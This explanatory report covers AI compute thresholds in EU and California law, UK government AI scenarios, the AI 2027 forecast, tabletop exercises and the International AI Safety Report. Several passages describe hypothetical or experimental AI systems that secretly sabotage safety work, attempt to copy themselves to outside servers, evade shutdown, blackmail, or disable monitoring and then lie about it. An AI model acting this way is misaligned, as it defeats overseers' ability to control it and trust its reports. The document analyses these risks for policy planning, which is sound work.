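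Treating the threshold as a filter is a good answer to the objection that thresholds catch harmless models. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork and testing, and under the AI Act the provider can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. It is a much weaker answer to Newsom's worry about small models, because nobody examines a model that the filter has let through. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as how many people use it, but SB 53 gives California no similar power. The state's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would remain outside the law until the legislature acted.

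GovAI and people who have worked there first suggested computing thresholds and have made most of the detailed case for them. But they have been open about the faults of thresholds, and the Commission's study recommends changing the figure that Europe chose.

### What applies in December 2026

| | European Union | California | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | None |
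| Other tests | The Commission can designate smaller models | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | None |
| Main duties | Notify the Commission, test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Publish safety frameworks and model reports, report critical incidents | No general duties for frontier developers |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | None |

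The European duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers since 2 August 2026. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover even models that a developer never releases to the public.

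European governments have tried to change the threshold. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold itself through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and simplified paperwork for smaller firms.

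The European duties also lack some detail. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, says that the Commission has not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models. The Commission points companies to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that following standards would.

The Commission has begun to use its powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recently had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Several campaign groups, including CeSIA, want the Commission to also check what companies declare about their computing and test results. The most demanding duties depend on those declarations, so a company could escape these duties by understating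 its compute if nobody checks.

SB 53 has applied in California since 1 January 2026. Federal law has no equivalent, and no federal statute has replaced the reports that Biden's order required. The Trump administration has intervened over particular models, for example by putting export controls on Anthropic's Mythos, but those controls do not depend on a computing threshold.

The administration and its allies in Congress have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters tried again with the annual defence bill that autumn and failed. By executive order in December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.

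An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 stays in force unless a court strikes it down, Congress overrides it or California changes it. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and voter surveys suggest that concern about AI and data centres was part of the reason. From January 2027, any bill to override state AI laws will need Democratic votes.

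## The UK Government Office for Science's AI scenarios

Foresight lets officials put off committing to one guess about which AI models will be dangerous, a commitment lawmakers have to make when they set a computing threshold. The officials describe several possible futures and stress-test a policy by checking how it would perform in each. British civil servants have done this twice for AI, in 2023 and in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). In one of the newer scenarios, an AI system secretly works against human control, so officials in health or transport may now be planning around an idea from existential-risk research.

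### Who writes the scenarios

Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, leads the Government Office for Science. According to its *About us* page, the office advises the Prime Minister and Cabinet, coordinates the scientific advisers in each department and is operationally independent. An older plan from the office describes its work as a "transmission mechanism" between scientists and policymakers. The office can offer departments a set of scenarios and help run a workshop, but it cannot make them change a plan.

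For administrative purposes, the office belongs to a larger department, which was the science department when the new scenarios came out on 15 June 2026. Five weeks later, Andy Burnham's government announced that it was closing that department, as Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026) reported. The office is now part of the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The old department and the AI Security Institute had each supplied some of the people who wrote the scenarios. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, warned that moving responsibilities around would create uncertainty and a loss of focus.

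The scenarios open with "This is not a statement of policy." The disclaimer is routine, and the Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025) has almost the same one. It is especially useful here because readers might otherwise take a passage about mass unemployment as the government's forecast. The Treasury would probably want to change such a passage before agreeing to it. The disclaimer lets civil servants describe futures that no minister wants to defend, but it also means that no minister has accepted the conclusions.

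### From 32 futures to five

The Government Office for Science quickly produced its first set of scenarios for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and later published it as *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). More than 70 experts from universities, companies and government contributed. The team listed 27 uncertain factors that could shape AI's future and grouped them into five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate.

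For each of the five uncertainties, the team described two extreme outcomes for 2030, which gave 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. It then compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations that made little sense. If two outcomes cannot occur together, this eliminates 2³ = 8 combinations, because each of the other three uncertainties can still turn out either way.

Thirteen combinations remained. Experts voted to choose five that were diverse and interesting, and the team wrote a story for each. The experts were choosing futures that would be useful to think about, so their vote is not evidence that any of the five is likely.

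A research company also presented the five futures to members of the public, who prioritised safety over capability and found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits. Critics of existential-risk research have asked for this kind of public involvement, though the Government Office for Science admits that the exercise was smaller and quicker than it should have been.

For the 2026 edition, the team kept most of this structure. It separated job losses from the general use of AI, bringing the number of uncertainties to six, and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on each. Scores of 1 and 5 represent the lowest and highest outcomes that seemed plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than the systems of mid-2026. The team sorted the scenarios into three trajectories, in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off. It adapted the earlier scenarios instead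 of choosing a new set, merging two into "Take-Off" and adding a more hopeful one, "Augmented Growth".

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
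| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score is good for security but bad for labour displacement. The scores are also approximate. Slow Burn, for example, scores 2 for access in an annex but 3 in the main text.

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because developers run short of chips and good data. AI writes nearly all code but is poor at original ideas and open-ended work. Many organisations restrict what it may do, and the job losses fall mainly on junior staff. Progress is just as slow in Open Frontier, but models that anyone can download almost catch up with the best private ones. Both businesses and criminals get cheap AI. Even at this pace, the slowest in the scenarios, operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown.

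In the next two futures, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth, dangerous accidents have led developers to take safety more seriously and allied countries to agree on standards. People still take part in most decisions, and overall unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market and British firms replace much of their office staff with AI. Only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones, and much of the profit goes abroad.

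### Take-Off

In the Take-Off scenario, the leading AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. AI has taken over AI research, setting off rapid recursive self-improvement. A partnership between the American government and the leading companies controls the best systems. The government gets each new system first. Its closest intelligence allies, including Britain, get limited access some months later, and the public gets access several months after that. China has nationalised its AI industry and is not far behind. Both countries neglect safety because they fear losing the race.

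The leading system acquired goals during training that include resisting human control. Its developers have not noticed, and they have let it run critical systems. It secretly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy, and a leaked memo suggests it tried to copy itself to an outside server. But each incident looks like a one-off, the fixes appear to work, and the system's reasoning is too opaque for anyone to check. People still formally approve the big decisions, but they almost always accept recommendations they struggle to understand.

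The main story ends there, with humans still nominally in charge. In a short outlook to 2040, the Government Office for Science suggests that such systems might attack infrastructure, misuse dangerous science or win over powerful people to keep or gain power. In the most extreme case, "this could pose an existential threat". An official who tests a plan only against the 2030 scenario will therefore not have to consider an existential catastrophe.

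The scenarios draw heavily on research on existential risk and AI safety. Their evidence includes theoretical work on why an AI system might seek power whatever its final goal, and an estimate that companies may spend over 100 times as much on making AI more capable as on making it do what its operators intend. The outside experts who reviewed or advised on the work included Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Sam Manning of GovAI and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind.

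The office gave existential risk much more weight in 2026 than in the first edition. In 2023, the closest scenario to Take-Off, "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", scored 4 out of 5 for safety, and the office noted that many experts thought existential risks very unlikely. In 2026, it listed "potentially even existential harms" among its main findings. Researchers deserve some credit for having already developed the ideas. But AI models had also changed, and the office could now cite experiments in which models deceived people or resorted to blackmail to avoid shutdown.

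### Testing one policy

The office's worksheet *Policy Stress-testing* (2024) describes a workshop of about two and a half hours. Ideally, each group takes one scenario and spends an hour deciding whether a policy is robust, redundant or needs modifying. Groups must not change their scenario to make the policy work better. The form for recording the results, *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), replaces "redundant" with "will not work". Keeping both options would be better, because a policy that fails to solve a problem is different from one that no longer has a problem to solve.

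Suppose officials tested a rule like the invented one discussed earlier, which would require a frontier developer to tell a British regulator within 72 hours of learning that a model has evaded its controls.

In the Open Frontier scenario, a delivery company in Leeds might download a powerful Chinese model, remove some safeguards while adapting it, and find a month later that the model has been renting servers for itself. The rule requires only developers to report such failures, and the model's developer doesn't know about this one. The group would probably mark the rule "modify" and suggest extending it to organisations that run powerful models, and perhaps to the cloud companies that rent them computers.

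In Take-Off, the developer is easy to identify. But the 72 hours start only when the developer learns that the model has evaded its controls, and this model is good at hiding that. A company in a race could decide that the leaked memo proved nothing and carry on. The American government, as a partner in the project, might also classify the incident as secret. The group would probably mark the rule, as written, "will not work". It might propose requiring companies to report unexplained behaviour as well as confirmed failures, and negotiating access to American incident reports before Britain comes to depend on the systems.

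The official who proposed the rule has learned that it relies on the same organisation controlling a model and noticing when it fails. In both futures, it would help if a team at the regulator collected reports of puzzling incidents from many organisations and looked for patterns that none of them would see alone. The Government Office for Science advises officials to look for actions like this that are useful in more than one scenario.

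The official cannot learn from the exercise how likely either future is, whether the new team would be worth its cost, or whether it would catch an AI system that had already deceived its own developers. The results depend on what the participants can imagine, and they may want the policy to pass. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) lists confirmation bias as a limitation of the method. It also advises that a policy should be fairly well developed before it is stress tested, so the method is more useful to people drafting a rule than to researchers who have only a framework.

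### What the office left out

The office deliberately gave no probabilities, reasoning that under deep uncertainty nobody can work out the odds by collecting more data. A low figure for Take-Off might also have encouraged departments to ignore it. But officials need some idea of the odds when they ask for money. Suppose the new team would cost £30 million and prevent £3 billion of damage in Take-Off and none in the other four futures. It would then be worth funding if the chance of Take-Off were above 1% (£30 million ÷ £3 billion). The scenarios don't help a treasury official judge whether the chance is nearer 0.1% or 10%, and they don't help the officials who have to score likelihood for the National Risk Register.

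Departments make their own unstated judgements about how likely each scenario is. When the health department adapted the scenarios, it assumed high AI capability and dropped Slow Burn and Open Frontier. That may well have been right, but it meant treating slow progress as too unlikely or too unimportant to plan for.

The scenarios also leave out any new policy by the British government. This makes sense, because nobody can test what a policy would add to a future that already includes it. Augmented Growth breaks this rule, however. In it, the EU and the Five Eyes countries, which include Britain, have already agreed on safety standards for the most capable systems, so an official could not use the scenario to test a proposal for such standards.

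The scenarios' 2030 end date has become more limiting over time. Both editions use it, so officials could look about seven years ahead in 2023 but less than four by June 2026. Four years is enough for a department's spending plans but short for passing a new law or building a power station. In the Take-Off scenario, the most capable systems appear only in 2029.

### How the assumptions compare with AI progress

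In June, the Government Office for Science reported that frontier models could succeed about half the time at software tasks that would take a person 12 hours. In March 2024 the figure was four minutes. Task length therefore doubled about 7.5 times in 23 months, or about once every three months. However, the evidence annex cites older research in which task length doubled about every seven months.

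METR, which makes these measurements, published new ones in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). It estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours in a new, harder set.

AI in the two middle scenarios can do jobs that would take an experienced person a month or longer, or at least 160 hours of work. If the length of task that AI can do doubled every seven months from 12 hours in February 2026, it would reach 160 hours around April 2028. If it doubled every 3.6 months from 27 hours in November 2026, it would reach 160 hours around August 2027. AI may improve more slowly at ordinary office work than at software, because developers can check code automatically. Even so, AI now looks likely to manage month-long tasks earlier than in the middle scenarios.

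Of the office's scenarios, Slow Burn has held up worst. Its capability score of 1 describes AI that in 2030 still cannot make breakthroughs without people. In October 2026, an internal Anthropic model working without human input found the core algorithm for refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science (Anthropic, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, 2026). In mathematics, AI had passed the office's minimum for 2030 within about four months.

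Slow Burn could still be right about jobs and the economy, because organisations may be slow to use what AI can do. The office accepts that capability could be high while adoption stays low, but none of its five scenarios describes this case. A department that wants to prepare for it would have to write its own scenario.

The Take-Off scenario depends on AI automating AI research, which has not happened yet. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. People still do most of the work, especially on longer tasks, but 2029 no longer looks like an extreme date for full automation.

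### Did any department change a decision?

The Government Office for Science describes the first set of scenarios as widely used across government and in regular demand. Thirteen departments and agencies, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, took part in workshops for the second set. This is evidence of interest, but the office does not name any decision that the scenarios changed.

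Its only detailed example is from the health department. Officials there chose three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. They examined what each would mean for patients, staff, fairness, and the health and care systems. Clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry then gave interviews about whether the scenarios were credible and what they might mean for care. The officials used the answers to improve the scenarios. The published account doesn't report any policy that passed, failed or changed.

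Stotles' *DHSC:FGO:AI Futures deep dive*, a copy of a contract notice for what appears to be the same project, records a payment of £50,000 to Frazer-Nash Consultancy. Beyond producing scenarios, one aim was to define two or three actions that would help the department use AI effectively and make the health system more resilient. Those actions would be the best evidence that the scenarios had an effect, but the department does not seem to have published them.

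The health department's version also left out some of the existential-risk research. The office uses "security" partly to mean whether AI will remain controllable and act as intended, but the department shifted the term to whether governance could manage risk without making Britain less competitive. Officials can use Take-Off to discuss dependence on American suppliers and barely mention a system that is deceiving its operators. That is understandable in a department that runs hospitals, but if every department adapts the scenarios to its own work, loss of control could become no department's responsibility.

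Departments do not have to use the scenarios. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reported that the office had recommended six actions to departments. Most of these are questions to discuss, such as how a team would meet its objectives in each future, and departments do not have to report their answers. There is demand for foresight in general. DSIT's *PS26195* (2026), a notice to suppliers, announced plans for a £9 million arrangement through which public bodies could hire foresight specialists. But a department can pay for a foresight workshop without changing its plans afterwards.

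### Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures

Singapore has put its foresight unit closer to political power. The government set up the Centre for Strategic Futures in 2009 and in 2015 moved it into the Strategy Group of the Prime Minister's Office, which coordinates policy across ministries. Officials had learned scenario planning from the oil company Shell, and the government has produced national scenarios every few years since the 1990s. The centre also looks for early signs of change, studies unlikely shocks and trains civil servants in these methods.

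Its location helps because colleagues in the same group can raise a warning from the centre with several ministries at once, while Britain's office has to persuade each department to take an interest. Britain has since moved some AI work closer to its own prime minister. In July 2026, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* announced a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser. The scenarios could gain a more powerful user if the taskforce chooses to work with them.

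Britain has been more open than Singapore about advanced AI. The Singaporean centre discusses technology in its *Foresight* publications, alongside subjects such as ageing and trade, but it does not seem to have published comparable AI scenarios. Outsiders who find an outdated doubling time in the British scenarios can ask the office to correct it. Singapore's government keeps much of its national scenario work private, so outsiders cannot check it in the same way or tell whether its prime minister has ever had to consider a future like Take-Off.

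## AI 2027 and tabletop exercises

JD Vance, the American vice-president, has read *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that five writers outside government put online in April 2025. *AI 2027* describes a future much like Take-Off. It ties the familiar worry about recursive self-improvement to particular months, offices and decisions, so a reader can ask what the President should do in October 2027.

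Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit. Eli Lifland is a highly ranked forecaster, Thomas Larsen had founded a policy group in Washington, and Romeo Dean was a student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more fun to read.

### A story with dates

*AI 2027* describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses each of its AI models to help build the next. China steals one of them. By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, a model that is better at AI research than any human and thinks roughly 50 times as fast. Its training rewarded it for seeming honest, which is easier to measure than honesty, and it has ended up with goals of its own. The company's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging the team's work. In October someone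 leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and a joint committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is two months behind.

The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, people stay in control, but very few hold power. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the sequel, describe these outcomes as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

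AI 2027 made no policy recommendations at first because it was meant as a prediction. The team wrote the race ending first because they found it more plausible, then asked what might keep humans in control from the same starting point. In the scenario, the options are already bad by October 2027, so even the slowdown ending includes many choices the team does not endorse.

A story this detailed can still help people who draft rules. In the scenario, OpenBrain has agreed to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as release to outside customers. It uses its most dangerous models internally, so the British government hears nothing about them. An official negotiating a real agreement could see from this how much the definition of "deployment" matters.

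### The forecasts underneath

The dates depend on what AI 2027 calls the AI R&D progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress on algorithms in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027. But better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which AI does not speed up, so overall progress is about 5.5 times as fast as normal (½ × 10 + ½ × 1).

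In the race ending, AI matches the best human coder in March 2027, can do all AI research as well as the best humans by August and surpasses people at every cognitive task by December. AI 2027 dates each step by estimating how long human researchers would need on their own, then shortening that time to allow for help from AI. A step that would take people five years takes six months if AI speeds up the work tenfold, but 20 months if the speedup is threefold. A modest error in the estimated speedup can therefore move the later dates by years. Its authors thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

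Critics concentrated on the first step, which AI 2027 dated partly from the growing length of the software tasks that AI can complete. The model allowed each doubling of task length to take less time than the one before, which makes the forecast dates much earlier. Critics also noticed that a graph the authors had posted did not show the model's typical path. The authors agreed about the graph and dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth. In July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model, Lifland moved his median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from 2031 to 2033. AGI here means AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks.

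By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their use of task lengths had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what length of task AI must handle before a company could do without its software engineers, or whether any finite length would be enough. The three now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up those engineers.

### The trouble with one vivid path

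A story made of ten independent steps, each 80% likely, has only about an 11% chance of coming true in full (0.8¹⁰), yet added detail tends to make a story feel more believable. In an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepted that vague claims are more likely to be true, but thought it worth working through specific hypotheses even when each one is unlikely. This is a good answer for researchers, because specific claims let readers say exactly where they disagree, but a busy minister may remember only the year in the title.

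The authors' view of the date was less simple than the title AI 2027 suggests. *Introducing AI 2027*, on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, explained at publication that Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028, and suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". 2027 was still his most likely single year, which can come well before the median when, as here, there is a long tail of later possibilities. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the authors complain that newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing their old most likely year with a newer median. The complaint is fair, but they had chosen the title and did not add an explanation to the front of the scenario until November 2025.

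Some people who work on AI policy had a different objection. They feared that officials given a choice between racing and slowing down would always choose to race, because most of them already think America must beat China.

### Attention and decisions

Vance's first public reaction was more open than that. Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, who had already interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast, spoke to the vice-president for *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025). Vance said he had read the paper. When Douthat asked whether the United States might have to pause AI development, Vance said he didn't know, since China might not pause too. It was remarkable for a small non-profit's scenario to get a vice-president to consider a pause publicly within two months of publication.

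It did not lead Vance to support slowing AI development. In September 2026 he rejected calls to do so and called AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse", according to Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*. CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed the idea that superintelligence could threaten human existence as a hoax in a post, and promised not to allow a slowdown. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) quotes him offering himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. He then announced the Super Intelligence Force, a government body that is headed by the director of national intelligence and includes Vance as a member, as Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

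Congress gave Kokotajlo a hearing only after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. On 30 September he testified at *Rogue AI* (2026), a hearing held by the Senate Homeland Security Committee's subcommittee on disaster management. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead. The chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause, an old legal principle that doesn't depend on a forecast for 2027.

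By then the AI Futures Project had proposals of its own. Its blog published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, in which a verified agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence until 2040, and some tentative ideas for American regulation in August. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, gave the senators two recommendations:

- The AI industry should be far more open about incidents. OpenAI had let the evaluator METR investigate only one of several, with six days on its premises.
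- Companies should move computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend about half of theirs on AI research and development, and suggested 10% as an example.

The second contains a number, but to turn it into a rule, somebody would have to define research computing tightly enough that a company could not relabel it as customer service, and give an agency the power to inspect the records. No public decision by the American government can yet be traced to *AI 2027*, although its authors have had access that most researchers never get.

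### The dates move out and back

For most of the first year, the forecasts moved later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to 75%. By their estimate, the gain in research speed from AI was only 17% of what they had predicted. This shortfall was more damaging because the whole scenario depends on that gain. The forecasts then began to move earlier with AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

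| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's view |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Even odds by 2028 |
| January 2026 | AGI | Even odds by December 2030 |
| April 2026 | AI that could replace a company's software engineers | Even odds by mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| September 2026 | Automated AI research | Even odds by the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | AI that could replace the best human AI researchers | Likely during 2027 |

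The November change followed a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance, and they said the model had been wrong. They now put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

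Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks that people are revising their views too quickly. He largely endorsed METR's findings at first but later had doubts. The report is about AI speeding up AI research, and he points out that it gives no evidence on whether an excellent AI researcher would soon excel at everything else. That may depend on gathering data in other fields, which takes time even for a very capable system. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the speed-up. His argument about other fields weakens the forecast for AGI much more than the forecast for automated research, and automated research would be enough to worry a government.

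Suppose an official needs two years to set up an office that can investigate AI incidents. If she had started when *AI 2027* appeared, she would have finished in April 2027. In January 2026, she could have used Kokotajlo's new median of December 2030 to justify waiting until the end of 2028 to start, but a plan to be ready on the median date has about a 50% chance of being late. If the November forecast is right, even an office begun that month would open too late. She could reasonably distrust all these dates, but opening two years late might leave nobody to investigate the incident that matters most, which is worse than wasting some salaries by opening two years early.

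Waiting for a warning sign instead of a forecast date would have helped only if most of the preparation was already done. The senators heard a forecast of "about 50% chance by end of 2028" on 30 September, and by 10 November their witness had changed it to an earlier date.

### How a tabletop exercise runs

A tabletop exercise puts officials in a scenario and has them make decisions. *AI 2027* draws on about 25 of these exercises.

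Suppose eight congressional aides spend an afternoon playing out the events of October 2027. A facilitator assigns the roles, which include the President, OpenBrain's chief executive, the head of its safety team and China's leader. An AI researcher plays Agent-4. In each turn, which covers a month, the players bargain for 20 minutes and write down their orders, and the facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. In the second turn, the facilitator hands out a newspaper article about the leaked memo. This is an inject, an event that no player chose. The President orders the company to switch Agent-4 off. The facilitator asks which law allows this, how anyone would check that no copies are still running, and whether anyone has told China, and none of the players can answer.

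In the debrief, the players drop their roles and discuss what they lacked. The aides might conclude that they need a legal power to order a shutdown, a way to verify one, and a contact in Beijing. They will probably remember these points better than if they had read them in a report. Unlike an ordinary policy stress test, the exercise also includes opponents who respond to what the players do.

Intelligence Rising is the best-documented game of this kind about AI. Shahar Avin, one of the Cambridge researchers who advised the House of Lords, helped create it. Teams play governments and companies that compete to develop advanced AI. In 2024, Avin and three colleagues described patterns that facilitators had seen in 43 games over four years. Races between the teams were destabilising, players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last, and cybersecurity and unexpected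 crises could change the course of a game.

These are facilitators' impressions of a teaching game, and the 43 games had similar rules, so they are not independent tests. Teams will race if the designers reward the team that gets ahead. The finding about agreements is more useful, because players who had every reason to compete still tried to cooperate and found out where their deals broke down.

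RAND, which wrote the American catastrophic-risk assessment, has also run AI crisis exercises in which players act as the President's senior security advisers. In its "Robot Insurgency" scenario, they face a wave of cyberattacks and do not know at first whether a hostile state, terrorists or uncontrolled AI systems are responsible. The distinction matters because threatening retaliation might deter a state but would have no effect on a runaway program, which a rival government might even help stop. After the Hugging Face incident, identifying the source of an attack looks like a practical question of who can examine a company's computers in the first few hours.

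Neither game can predict what a real president would do. The players often know that the subject is AI risk before they arrive, they lose nothing if they choose badly, and an aide playing the President has never run for election. Exercises more reliably reveal missing powers, plans and equipment, but governments do not always fix these gaps. In October 2016, British officials rehearsed a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country was not ready for one. By June 2020, according to the public inquiry into Covid-19, they had completed eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations.

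## The International AI Safety Report

Officials who distrust a single story that puts dates on future events, such as *AI 2027*, can turn to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by about 100 experts. Governments agreed to support it in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. According to the report, some experts think AI could cause human extinction. Ministers from Britain, France and India have written forewords to it.

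### Experts who give no advice

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, chairs the project. An interim report came out in May 2024. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025, and the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), in February 2026.

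Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel for the first edition. The panel only comments on drafts. An independent team writes the report, and Bengio has final responsibility for it. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, provide the secretariat. People from GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience helped write the 2026 edition, as did Sayash Kapoor, a well-known sceptic about catastrophic risk.

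The International AI Safety Report describes choices that policymakers face, such as whether to regulate what AI systems may access in critical settings like power grids, but it does not recommend specific policies. This makes the project easy to join, because a government can nominate an expert without committing itself to anything. Even so, the United States, which had a Commerce Department official on the first panel, declined to back the second edition. This was a serious loss because most of the leading AI developers are American.

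The UN's climate panel also avoids prescribing policy, but government delegates approve its summaries for policymakers line by line, which makes the findings hard for governments to disown later. Its scientists give words for probability fixed meanings, so "likely" means at least 66%. Bengio's team doesn't need government approval and can publish within about two months of finishing, but governments don't have to accept its conclusions.

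### Loss of control, edition by edition

The International AI Safety Report draws on existential-risk research mainly in its section on loss of control. The report (Bengio, 2025) limits the term to cases with no clear way to regain control. People might hand over decisions to AI systems until they no longer supervise those decisions, or the systems might actively resist control. The section concentrates on active resistance.

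The table shows how the reports described the disagreement over its likelihood. It starts with *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) and includes *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), the first of two shorter updates between editions.

| Publication | How likely is loss of control? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | The likelihood of extreme failures is "highly contentious" | Little research, so mainly expert opinion |
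| First edition, January 2025 | Some experts think it implausible, some think it likely within several years, and some give it a modest likelihood but think its severity deserves attention | Rudimentary versions of the necessary abilities in models such as OpenAI's o1 |
| Update, October 2025 | Nobody knows what the laboratory results mean for real use | A few studies in which models recognised a test and misled the evaluators |
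| Second edition, February 2026 | Some experts think it implausible, and others think it likely enough to deserve attention | Models regularly recognise tests, and some have switched off simulated monitoring |

The 2026 wording no longer mentions experts who think loss of control is likely. "Likely enough to deserve attention" could describe the view of someone who puts the chance at 2%. An official who compared only these sentences might conclude that experts had become less worried, even though the experimental evidence had become stronger.

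In the first edition, Bengio also made a statement that officials could check. He wrote that AI was unlikely to become capable enough for loss of control within several years unless progress was extremely rapid, in which case nobody could rule it out. A year later, Bengio and colleagues wrote in the same section only that the timing was uncertain. METR's measurements suggest that progress has sped up since then, so the older statement would now be more useful.

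The best addition in 2026 is the report's discussion of where people use AI systems. To escape control, a system would need the ability, a tendency to use it and a setting that provides the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking how critical the setting is, what the system can reach and what it has permission to do. A system that can rent cloud servers has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. A regulator could much more easily limit which accounts and servers a model may use than write a rule about the model's goals.

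Most of the evidence still came from laboratories. In one experiment, researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false answers about it. Models can evidently do such things, but the instruction makes the experiment weak evidence about what they would do in ordinary use.

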